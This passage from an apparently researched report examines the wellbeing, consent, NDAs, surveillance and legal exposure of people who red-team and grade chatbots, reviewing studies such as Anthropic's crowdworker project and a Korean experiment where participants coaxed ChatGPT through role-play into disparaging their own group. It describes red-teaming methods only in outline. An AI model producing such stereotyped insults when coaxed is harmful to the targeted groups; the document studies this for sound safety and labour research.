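The survey's numbers are less alarming, though most of them combine all three kinds of worker. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", at 3.46 on a five-point scale. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, at 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People tended to sleep worse if they spent more hours a week with the content or worked longer without a break. These correlations were moderate, at 0.36 and 0.43, and do not prove that the content caused the worse sleep.

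Zhang and colleagues report few results separately for red-teamers, and some of these suggest a lighter load. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with potentially harmful content, and a median of an hour and a half at a stretch. In the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. But eight of the nine red-teamers dealt with hate speech and eight with self-harm, compared with 78% of the whole sample for each. Five of the nine had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 72% of all respondents. One interviewee said they did not use it because the work had not affected them enough.

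Workshop participants voted on eleven problems that Zhang and colleagues had identified in the survey and interviews. Psychological and physical symptoms from generating or reviewing harmful content were among the six problems with the strongest agreement, while moral injury was among the three with the least. The vote is weak evidence about red-teamers because half of the participants were content moderators or analysts, but it suggests that most content workers do not see guilt as their main problem.

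Later papers have cited AURA for more than it can support. Citing AURA and press accounts, Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report moral injury, guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD, but AURA did not measure those symptoms separately in red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues also cite it for moral injury, though they add that little empirical research exists on the subject. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three papers and Mary Gray co-wrote two, so the papers' agreement adds less than it would if separate groups had collected separate evidence.

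Guilt about attacking a model was not prominent in Ren and colleagues' 2025 interviews with practitioners in China. The harms people described came mostly from exposure. They complained of exhausting, repetitive labeling and of graphic or pornographic images. One woman said a former colleague had told her that looking at AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. Managers in her company gradually moved this work from men to women, whom they saw as less likely to quit.

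One of those red-teamers did express guilt, but toward colleagues who also had to deal with the harmful material, saying "I feel like I'm also contributing to the mental harm." That guilt concerns real people, so it does not depend on whether a chatbot can be wronged. Another tester found the work "very meaningful" because he was not attacking anyone to steal information or break the law. The two may have felt differently because they had different views of whom their work affected.

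### Anthropic's crowdworkers and the missing survey

The strongest claim that red-teaming is harmless comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's early crowdworker project. The researchers asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers made almost 39,000 attacks, usually in conversations of one to four turns. After each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of the conversation they rated how well their attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues report that the workers enjoyed the task, did not experience significant negative emotions and felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful.

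Pendse and colleagues accept this as a case in which red-teamers felt good about their work. However, the only well-being scores that Ganguli and colleagues published come from the Review Task, in which workers reviewed transcripts of earlier conversations rather than carrying out attacks. Ganguli and colleagues liken that task to content moderation. Fifteen people returned 49 responses, rating how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

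Average scores for negative feelings were low: 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 0.16 for "hostile", compared with 1.73 for "attentive" and 0.92 for "inspired". One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun". But averages can hide a few people in difficulty. With 49 responses, an average of 0.24 for "ashamed" could come from a dozen mild ratings or from three at the top of the scale, with the rest at zero. The same person could also respond several times, so the responses may come from fewer than 49 people.

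The reviewers also worked under unusually good conditions. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour, let them preview and skip transcripts, and kept in daily contact through a chat channel. The researchers sent the survey through the same channel. They removed identifying details from the responses, but some workers may still have hesitated to complain to the people giving them work.

The claim about the attackers therefore rests on informal feedback and any surveys that Anthropic did not publish. It may well be true. Attackers chose their own topics, received clear warnings, and could stop after any set of five conversations. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 600 each, and it is hard to believe that many of them found the task unbearable. But they may have been the people it bothered least. Ganguli and colleagues do not report why most of the others did so much less.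 Boredom and better-paid work are likely reasons, and distress could be another.

### Why the findings differ

The studies appear to conflict largely because they covered different periods. Anthropic's survey measured how reviewers felt just after a task, so it could not detect lasting guilt. Zhang and colleagues asked about the longer-term effects of a job. A tester can enjoy outwitting a model and later be troubled by that enjoyment. If the link Zhang and colleagues found between skill and self-reproach is real, the most successful testers could feel both the most enjoyment and the most guilt.

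Choice probably matters too. Anthropic's crowdworkers could avoid any subject that upset them, but an employee assigned to child abuse or violent extremism may have to return to it every day and may not be free to refuse. Someone who volunteers to trick a chatbot into swearing has a very different job, though both are called red-teamers. The models in Anthropic's 2022 project also answered only in text, while some of the worst complaints in China concerned images.

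How researchers found and questioned people could explain some of the rest. Zhang's survey and Ren's interviews asked directly about negative effects or stress, which makes people more likely to think of some. Ren's interviews also reached few people who had left the work, and in at least one Chinese company men who disliked testing for pornography had resigned or moved to other tasks. As in the surveys of moderators, one bias overstates harm and the other understates it.

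On this evidence, red-teaming probably does not distress most people who do it briefly and choose their own topics. A smaller number of testers, who spend long periods inventing abuse or playing a persona they detest, may well suffer guilt that a moderator would not. The evidence for this is a few first-hand accounts and some analogies of uneven quality. It justifies asking red-teamers about guilt as well as nightmares, but it does not establish that red-teaming is more harmful overall than moderation, which often involves many more hours of exposure.

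None of these studies reports results from a questionnaire designed to detect moral injury in red-teamers. The closest thing is the word "ashamed" in Anthropic's survey of reviewers. None of the studies assessed testers before they started and again months later. Organizers of the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming event took the lack of visits to the on-call therapists as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that stigma and lack of awareness also keep people away from therapists. Little of the available research examines whether an attack hurts more when its subject is the tester's own identity, though a Korean experiment has begun to address this.

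## Testing for prejudice against one's own group

Prejudice can be hard for outsiders to notice. Most people may take a remark for a compliment or a plain fact when its targets have heard it as an insult all their lives. This is a good reason to have members of the targeted group test chatbots for bias. But a red-teamer's work includes provoking bias as well as spotting it, so a member of a stigmatized group has to coax the model into insulting people like himself and then read the insult closely enough to grade it.

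The most direct evidence of how this testing affects testers comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Sieun Kim and colleagues in South Korea presented the paper in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

### The Korean experiment

*Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. People who attended one can be at a disadvantage in hiring, dating and marriage. The prejudice is easy to defend because a place at an elite university looks like a reward for effort, although family income and home region also affect who gets one.

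Kim and colleagues advertised on two Korean online forums, warning that the content might be offensive, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers wanted people whom the stereotype had already hurt, so they asked applicants to describe such experiences. They also screened applicants with a questionnaire about trauma symptoms and excluded seven who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. They chose 20 people aged 19 to 38. At least nine were still undergraduates, although the paper sometimes calls the participants graduates.

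Each participant joined a video call, had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, and then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, disparage people from regional universities. Participants filled out questionnaires immediately before and after the task. They then took a short break with a guided breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing. They received $38 for two to two and a half hours and could stop at any time without losing pay.

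Many participants based their attacks on their own experiences. One private tutor had heard that local parents wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so the tutor asked ChatGPT to play a parent gossiping about a *jibangdae* applicant. Playing the parent, ChatGPT said the applicant looked shabby and lacked confidence, though neither detail was in the prompt. In all, participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful.

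| Measure | Change after the task | Size (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, self-rated from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | below .001 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | below .001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | .005 |
| Group self-esteem, overall | Fell | 0.47 | .049 |
| Group self-esteem: feeling like a worthy member | Fell | 0.61 | .013 |
| Group self-esteem: belief that others value the group | Fell | 0.49 | .040 |
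| Group self-esteem: own opinion of the group | No significant change | Not reported | .118 |
| Group self-esteem: importance of the group to one's identity | No significant change | Not reported | .086 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | .241 |
| Positive mood | No significant change | 0.08 | .708 |

Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the spread of changes across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The paper does not give effect sizes for individual self-esteem and positive mood, but they can be calculated from its test statistics.

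Distress and negative mood clearly rose. The fall in overall group self-esteem is much less certain, because its p-value is barely below the usual threshold of .05. Kim and colleagues ran ten of these tests, which raises the chance of a false positive, and they do not report correcting for it.

They also emphasize the contrast between group self-esteem, which fell, and individual self-esteem, which they call stable, and suggest that participants found ways to protect their view of themselves. But individual self-esteem did fall by 0.27, and with only 20 people, a change smaller than about 0.47 could not have reached significance. Participants may therefore have either protected their individual self-esteem or lost a little of it.

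The contrast matters to Kim and colleagues because of research on stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their group. This pressure can make them perform worse, as when women do worse on a math test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at math. The researchers write that personal and group self-esteem typically fall together under this pressure. They did not test whether the session made anyone worse at a task, so their results show some of the feelings that go with stereotype threat but not the loss of performance that defines it.

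A larger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group. Anyone might feel worse after spending 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce insults, regardless of whom they targeted. To isolate the effect of belonging to the target group, the researchers would have needed people from Seoul universities to make the same attacks, or the same participants to elicit insults about a different group. Participants' awareness of stigma might also have risen because they spent the session thinking about the stereotype, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

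The study also had no follow-up. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires before the break and the debriefing, so the scores cannot show whether the distress lasted even an hour. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers relied on people to come forward. The choice of participants could have skewed the results in either direction, because the researchers looked for people whom the stereotype had hurt but excluded those with certain trauma symptoms.

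The interviews offer some evidence that belonging to the group matters. Several participants treated the chatbot's insults as evidence of what other Koreans privately believe, because the model had learned from so many people's writing. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Someone outside the group could find the same reply offensive without wondering whether it was true of them.

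That participant was one of two who had said the stereotype did not make them uncomfortable at all. The other failed in every attack but still felt ashamed of having used his own experiences to try to get ChatGPT to call him inferior. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason not to accept people for this work just because they say the subject doesn't bother them.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Another participant felt some guilt about writing discriminatory prompts and passing off other people's experiences as their own. This guilt is closer to the moral injury discussed earlier than to being hurt by an insult.

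### What participants said they gained

Despite all this, 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They were proud of getting better at the attacks. They also learned how easily a chatbot can be led into saying something harmful, and some came to see themselves as protecting others from it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a gain in agency, in which passive users of AI became its "guardians".

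The evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for the distress. None of the questionnaires measured agency, so the claim rests on interviews that the research team conducted soon after teaching participants that red-teaming makes AI safer. People who have just chosen to do something unpleasant also have a reason to decide it was worthwhile. Still, participants spoke openly about the distress. One said the replies had hurt and saddened her but that she was proud of completing the attack.

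These gains had not cancelled out the distress by the end of the task. Positive mood did not rise, so the gains seem to reflect a judgment that the experience was worth the distress, rather than an improvement in how people felt. Someone who donates a kidney may likewise be glad to have done it and still be in pain. A sense of purpose might help people recover later, but only a follow-up could show that.

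Some of the gains also depend on whether developers act on the results. One woman hoped that her hurt would help make AI more ethical, but the paper does not report that any developer acted. Learning that chatbots are easy to manipulate is valuable even if no developer acts, but people could learn it by attacking a model on a less personal subject. However, one participant said she had not realized how harmful stereotypes in AI could be until she faced ones about herself.

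The researchers' definition of success added to the conflict. Participants succeeded when the chatbot insulted their own group and failed when it refused. Refusals left several of them both disappointed and relieved. Kim and colleagues propose counting good replies as successes too, so that testers have something to look for besides insults, but they did not test the idea.

### Do members of a group see more harm?

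Kim and colleagues justify using in-group testers (members of the group under attack) partly by citing a Google DeepMind study. They write that in-group raters in the study judged the same conversation as more harmful than out-group raters did, but this overstates the study's results.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, recruited 313 people in the United States to attack a chatbot, grade the conversations, or do both. When attacks involved race or gender, raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules 45% of the time, compared with 39% for other raters. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was significant for hate speech (50% compared with 41%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% compared with 41%) could easily be chance.

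Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations. The raters' written reasons may be more informative than the percentages. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more willing to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer, but they were more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark.

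A later study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), compared in-group and out-group raters on the same material and often found the opposite pattern. In it, 828 people in the United States rated 6,822 short posts and exchanges, most of them machine-written, about eight groups. Each item had about three in-group and three out-group raters. The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of items, and out-group raters were more likely to call an item toxic. They rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group raters did, and content about Asian people as less toxic.

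Some of that disagreement would exist between any two small panels, since raters in this study agreed only moderately overall. But identity does appear to matter. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had already given the same online comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither, and found significant differences in how they rated comments about identity. The three studies together support the claim that members of a group judge harm differently, but not that they always see more of it. Outsiders can miss an insult, but they can also see one in language that the group itself uses without offense.

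These studies are about judging, which does not require anyone to provoke an insult. Weidinger and colleagues also compared attackers and found no significant advantage for members of the target group, who got the chatbot to break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, against 29% for outsiders. One of Kim's participants thought that people who had never experienced a stereotype couldn't ask the deeper questions. That may be true of prejudices less familiar to outsiders than those about race and gender in the United States, but Kim's study had no outsiders to compare.

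If group members' advantage is mainly in judging, developers could ask outsiders to make the attacks and members to assess the results. Members would still have to read the insults, but they would not have to draw on their own humiliations to write them. Developers can also limit how much toxic material a rater reads. Goyal and colleagues chose their comments so that software had scored only about 30% as likely to be toxic. A similar limit would make little sense for a red-teamer, whose job is to get as much harmful output as possible.

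### The dispute over extraction

Some critics object to the arrangement itself, in which a company asks people whom prejudice has already harmed to relive it and then keeps the improved product. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate this with an invented example. Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, labels photographs so that a company's image generator will depict Vietnamese culture accurately. The company pays her once and gives her no share in the data or the model. It then charges for access, so her community may have to pay for an improvement that relied on her work. Textbook publishers might also stop hiring Vietnamese advisers because the software does well enough without them.

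Thuy is fictional, so her example shows how inclusion could exploit people but not how often it does. She also labels cultural artifacts, which is much less painful than provoking insults. Gillespie and colleagues apply the objection directly to red-teaming, warning that asking marginalized people to explain their own marginalization can become exploitative, and that companies may rely unfairly on the few minority employees they have. They cite Dalal and colleagues for the first point, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Kim's participants knew what they were volunteering for and could leave with full pay. An employee whose manager asks her to test for racism because she is Black may find it much harder to say no.

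The counterargument is that excluding members of the targeted groups makes the tests worse, and that their communities then suffer from the failures the tests miss. Gillespie and colleagues also accept this, noting that social media companies first relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated harms to women and to racial and sexual minorities. Weidinger and colleagues add that most red-teamers in earlier projects were white, heterosexual and without disabilities.

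Suvarna and colleagues found that existing toxicity detectors agreed with in-group raters only 63.6% of the time on average. A model they trained on in-group ratings did better. This shows that tools built without a group's judgments can fail to reproduce them, which matters if the people a remark is aimed at should have the most say in whether it is an insult. The result cannot prove that the group is right, because in-group opinion was the standard in both cases.

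The reply is persuasive about whom to consult, but it does not address the complaint about the terms of participation. Dalal and colleagues say they do not oppose including marginalized communities. They want developers to be honest about who will benefit, and they favor arrangements that give communities some ownership and power over the result. Even under a fair contract, everyone in the group would share the benefits of a less prejudiced chatbot, while only the few who tested it would bear the distress. That is a reason to use no more in-group attackers than a test needs, and to show first that outsiders could not make the attacks equally well.

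## What testers are told, what they may say and how they are watched

The volunteers in the Korean experiment got a warning and could leave with full pay. Many people who test AI for a living work on worse terms. They may not know what the next item contains or which company wants it graded, and they may have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

Doctors and researchers usually treat consent as informed when they have explained the risks and the person understands them, chooses freely and can stop later without penalty. Ethics committees check for this in research, but employers do not normally need a committee's approval for a labeling job. Employers would find it hard to meet all four conditions even if they wanted to.

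### Agreeing to work that nobody can fully describe

A developer can warn a red-teamer to expect racist abuse, but it cannot tell her which insult the model will produce. Raters whose queues mix different kinds of content may get even less warning.

Companies also withhold facts they do know. Mercor does not tell its contractors whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, so they cannot refuse to work for a particular developer. Even the pay can be unclear. Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary* describes a New York journalist who received several recruiting messages in 2024 for Outlier, the platform where Scale AI's freelancers write prompts and grade chatbot answers. The rates in the messages ranged from $21 to $40 an hour.

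A warning also helps less if people misjudge how they will react, as at least one of the Korean participants did.

Workers also need to be able to read what they signed. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) used European data-protection law to obtain contracts and NDAs that outsourcing firms had never given to their content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. The finding applies to AI testers only by analogy, but at least one outsourcing firm, Sama, has sold both content moderation and AI testing.

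How freely workers can refuse a job depends on what they would lose by refusing. The contractor whom bianet calls Victoria, a communications expert, turned to a platform after her main client cut its budget. She could decline the job, but she was short of money. Sama's labelers would have lost their bonus if they had left OpenAI's project.

Consent can also become outdated when the work changes. Soon after Victoria started, her client sharply cut the time for each task and tripled the number of people on the project, so she was no longer doing the job she had accepted. A labeler who agrees to read about sexual abuse has not agreed to look at pictures of it, which Sama later began collecting for OpenAI. Anthropic's early crowdworkers could stop after any set of five conversations, which comes close to renewing consent as the work goes on. That is easy to arrange with hundreds of interchangeable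 workers but would be much harder for a team of four with a release deadline.

### What an NDA keeps people from saying

An NDA for this kind of work commonly covers the client's name, the instructions, the tools and the material. A rater who has spent the day reading about the murder of a child may therefore not know whether she can tell her husband why she is upset. If she has no copy of the agreement, she cannot check, and the safest course is to tell him nothing, even if the NDA would allow her to.

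A tester's promise of confidentiality to a client can also limit what she says in therapy. Her therapist has a professional duty to keep her secrets, but that duty does not release her from the promise. She could describe her nightmares without mentioning the project, but treatment for trauma often involves going over what happened in detail, and she has promised not to disclose those details.

Platform contractors may never meet the colleagues on their project, who already know the material and so should be safer to talk to. Victoria's project ran on the messaging service Slack, where team leaders rarely answered questions and some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. bianet also reports, without naming a source, that platforms watched Slack channels for disgruntled contractors. Losing this contact could matter, since the research on moderators suggests, but does not prove, that supportive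 colleagues soften the effect of disturbing material.

The law protects some speech whatever a tester's contract says. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from trade-secret liability if they tell a government official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation of the law. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and conditions with one another, but it excludes independent contractors, which is how most platforms classify their workers. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers self-employed people who report certain breaches of EU law, and a contract cannot waive its protections. Because these laws are meant for reporting wrongdoing and organizing at work, they offer little protection to a rater who only wants to talk to her family about what she read that day.

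### How Outlier watches its contractors

Platforms also ask workers to accept being watched. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier on October 27, 2026. Each is on behalf of one worker, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main base in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the complaints went to four national regulators. noyb puts the number of Outlier freelancers at more than 900,000, three times Sacra's estimate for Scale AI's contractors. The complaints cannot show how many of these freelancers had the same experience.

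noyb alleges that tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook track people while they work. According to CNA, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris that supported the complaints, found that it could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* adds an allegation that the tracking extends to what people do on their devices outside Outlier. Sending data to an advertising company does not prove that the company used it for advertising, as Volny.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* points out.

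In the complaints, noyb also objects that Scale AI repeats identity checks without explaining why. For these checks, workers have to film their faces and upload an identity document to a firm called Persona. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb alleges that none got an answer.

Another Outlier monitoring tool captures the screen on certain projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the notice about it that Scale AI published in August 2026. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video, and these captures can include private messages and other open tabs. Software checks the captures, and in severe cases Scale AI can suspend an account or withhold pay over a single one.

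| Method | What it records | Scale AI's stated purpose | Part of noyb's complaints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web trackers | Internet address, identifiers and pages visited; allegedly also keystrokes and mouse movements | Analyzing use of the site; marketing | Yes |
| Persona's identity checks | Identity documents and video of the face | Checking identity and skills; preventing fraud | Yes |
| Screen capture on some projects | About one picture a minute, sometimes video | Accurate pay, confidentiality and fraud prevention | No |

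noyb bases its case on national laws and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It argues that Scale AI may not place trackers without consent, that it collects more than it needs, that the face checks break the rules on biometric data, and that workers have a right to see their data. Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate", according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company replied that it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. It added that workers opt in to screen recording and switch it on themselves, and that it does not sell their data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled, and taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs* expects the cases to take at least several months.

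Scale AI's appeal to consent fits poorly with its August notice, which says the company does not rely on consent under the GDPR for screen capture. It relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Relying on that ground may be more honest, because consent means little from someone who needs the money. Popular AI reports that people who refuse can stay on Outlier and take unmonitored projects, but cannot start or continue a paid session that requires the tool.

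Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the same legal ground for the identity checks. That ground is weaker for these checks, because the GDPR requires a stricter one, such as explicit consent, for biometric data that identify a person. Scale AI may ask for explicit consent separately, so the policy alone does not show whether it meets this requirement.

The policy supports the company's claim of disclosure on one point, because it tells contributors that Scale AI shares personal information with social media and advertising networks to advertise on them. But accepting a face check to prevent fraud does not mean a worker accepts that Facebook may learn when she is working. Meta, which owns Facebook, also owns 49% of Scale AI and is one of its customers.

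### The case for secrecy and checks

Platforms do have reasons to check on people who work from home. Someone could pass the skills test and then hand the account to a less qualified friend, or have a chatbot write the answers. The client would then be paying for expert judgments but training its model on the friend's or the chatbot's work. Honest contractors would also suffer if clients stopped trusting the platform. Scale AI also needs some record of time worked to pay people correctly, and a source told Eastern Eye that this was the purpose of the screenshots.

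A record of hours could also protect workers, for example when a platform underpays them. But the platform keeps the record, and if noyb is right about the unanswered requests, workers who asked for their records did not get them.

Secrecy protects clients from one another, because a developer's grading instructions show what it wants its next model to do, and a competitor could learn a lot from them. Scale AI said in 2023 that it had set up another of its platforms, Remotasks, under a separate name to protect customers' confidentiality. Secrecy also matters in safety testing because a model trained on leaked test questions may pass without being any safer, and a leaked jailbreak may work for anyone until the developer fixes it.

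These are good arguments for keeping clients' prompts, instructions and test results private and for checking who is doing the work, but they don't justify barring a rater from telling a therapist that she read a description of torture, or putting advertising companies' trackers on the pages where people work. A narrower NDA and a tool that recorded only working time would meet most of the needs Scale AI describes.

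### When the platform loses the data

Monitoring can harm workers long after a session ends. On March 27, 2026, an attacker compromised two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, and gained a way into the many companies that used it. Mercor, one of those companies, confirmed the attack four days later, according to *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice to possible clients from the law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data.

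By April 23, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. teiss reports that the breach affected thousands of people. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor gave clients data collected by monitoring their computers and trained AI models on their interviews. Mercor says that it "strongly" disputes the claims, which it calls speculative, and that it acted quickly to remedy the breach.

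The breach is not in doubt, but most of the details about what leaked come from people seeking damages or from criminals with a reason to exaggerate. The claim about recordings has some independent support. Futurism reports that the news site TechCrunch saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which included material referring to Slack and videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

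Contractors could also lose work when their own data leaks. Meta paused its projects with Mercor while it investigated the breach. Futurism suggests that clients such as Meta worried less about the contractors than about rivals learning how they train their models. If so, the breach strengthens the argument for secrecy, but it is also a reason to monitor contractors less, because the screenshots a platform takes can leak.

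A leaked screenshot could be especially damaging to a red-teamer. It might show her typing racist insults, or asking a chatbot for help grooming a child, with nothing to indicate that this was her job. The suits described here do not allege that this has happened.

The longer a platform keeps its records, the more a breach can expose. Scale AI deletes ordinary screen captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, according to Popular AI. It keeps facial measurements for up to two years after a worker's last contact, and its 2025 policy sets no fixed limit for images of identity documents. A breach might therefore expose facial data from people who stopped working there long ago, along with about a week of current workers' screenshots.

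### The end of Meta's contract with Sama

Salaried workers at outsourcing firms are watched closely too. Arends interviewed Grace (a pseudonym), who had worked for Sama in Nairobi for more than ten years and earned about $230 a month before tax. On her night shifts she checked in with a biometric scan and turned on attendance software. Meta's own system recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks.

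In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's camera glasses captured intimate recordings and that the company said little about how it stored and used them. Sama's staff helped train the AI in those glasses. Grace said that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight the day the story came out. A hunt for the source then began, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". On April 16 Sama announced that it was making more than 1,000 people redundant after receiving notice from Meta.

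The workers say they lost their jobs because of the newspaper story, and Grace said this was what they had been told. The companies have given a different and much less detailed account in public. In its press release, Sama cited the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act and promised to treat people "with care and respect". Neither point explains why Meta left. Meta said only that Sama was the employer, and neither company answered Arends's request for comment. The timing fits the workers' account, but two months passed between the story and the redundancies, and Meta could also have had commercial reasons.

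Sama's workers had heard a similar explanation in 2022, when managers told the labelers on OpenAI's project that it was ending because of a magazine article about Sama's work for Facebook. Whether or not either explanation was true, a worker who believes both would conclude that talking to a journalist can put a thousand colleagues out of work.

Fear of this kind can also keep people from using the help their employer offers. Sama provided trained counselors on site, but Grace had seen them having lunch with top managers. A worker who thinks the company is searching for a leaker may not want to tell such a counselor what she saw on her screen.

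Clients could favor suppliers that treat testers better, but they may not know which ones do. Silva's report for SOMO gives the example of Amazon's Augmented AI, a cloud service that lets businesses hire human reviewers from recommended vendors. According to Arends, SOMO found that such platforms do not appear to screen vendors for working conditions or tell customers about them. Silva told Arends that large technology companies create the conditions of this work and could use their power to improve them.

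### The same passage on different terms

To see how these terms affect exposure, suppose that Ana grades chatbot answers on the terms that Clubic attributes to Outlier. She has 20 minutes for each task and earns $20 an hour, so a task finished on time pays about $6.67. A late one pays half, about $3.33. Most of her tasks are harmless, but once or twice a day she has to grade a detailed story about the torture of a child.

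After reading one of these stories, Ana needs ten minutes away from the screen. If she takes the break before submitting her grade, she exceeds the time limit and loses half her pay for the task. She could submit the grade first and then rest, but on a project like Victoria's, where other workers took new tasks within seconds, she might return to an empty queue and wait unpaid. She goes straight to the next item because that costs her the least money.

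Bonuses can add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told CNA that workers had described Outlier bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker would have about seven minutes for each task with no sleep, or less than five with eight hours of sleep. Those tasks must have been shorter than Ana's, but someone trying to earn the bonus would have no time to recover between them.

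Ana does not tell her husband about the story because she thinks her NDA forbids it. She does not ask to skip such items because she fears that the platform will stop sending her work. If she starts having nightmares, she has the same reason to hide them from the only people who could change her tasks. The project may then end overnight, leaving nobody responsible for asking how she is. One man told bianet that an email had dismissed his team of 30 after two years.

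Anthropic's early reviewers, who earned a similar hourly rate, could skip a transcript and could contact the researchers every day. Under those terms, Ana could refuse to read the story, or she could read it, tell someone that it had upset her, and recover before reading another.

Real contractors report strain from such terms even without disturbing content. Victoria's paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, and she was relieved to quit after little more than two months. bianet cites research, mostly on low-paid online piecework, that links an unpredictable supply of tasks to distress and burnout. It also cites a finding that electronically monitored employees are nearly twice as likely to think their job harms their mental health. These findings don't measure how much such terms worsen the effect of reading a disturbing passage. A platform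 could find out fairly cheaply by letting a random half of its contractors pause the timer after reading one, and comparing them with the rest.

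## Legal risks that testers run

A tester who follows all her employer's rules can still break the rules of the company whose chatbot she is testing, or even a criminal law. Good motives may not protect her. To find out whether a chatbot will write a threat, for example, she has to ask for one, and her request looks the same as a request from someone who intends to send the threat.

### Terms of service and hacking laws

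Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, banned much of what red-teamers do, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards or produce hate speech. If a tester breaks the terms, the developer can close the account or sue.

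Account suspensions are the more common problem. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without giving a reason. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and the company may also block the credit card and email address the researcher needs to open a new account.

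In the United States, a developer could also sue under two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 bans access to a computer without authorization or beyond what the owner has authorized. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, misusing legitimate access does not by itself violate the CFAA, so a tester who only types a forbidden question into her own account is probably safe from this law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers who wanted to study bias in generative AI petitioned for an exemption, but the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, declined in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms.

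| Rule | Who can act on a breach | Would the tested developer's permission help? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The developer | Yes |
| CFAA | The developer or prosecutors | Mostly, because the offense depends on a lack of authorization |
| DMCA, section 1201 | Companies harmed by the breach; prosecutors, if it was willful and for profit | Partly, because others may own the copyrighted works |
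| Laws against child sexual abuse images | Prosecutors | No |

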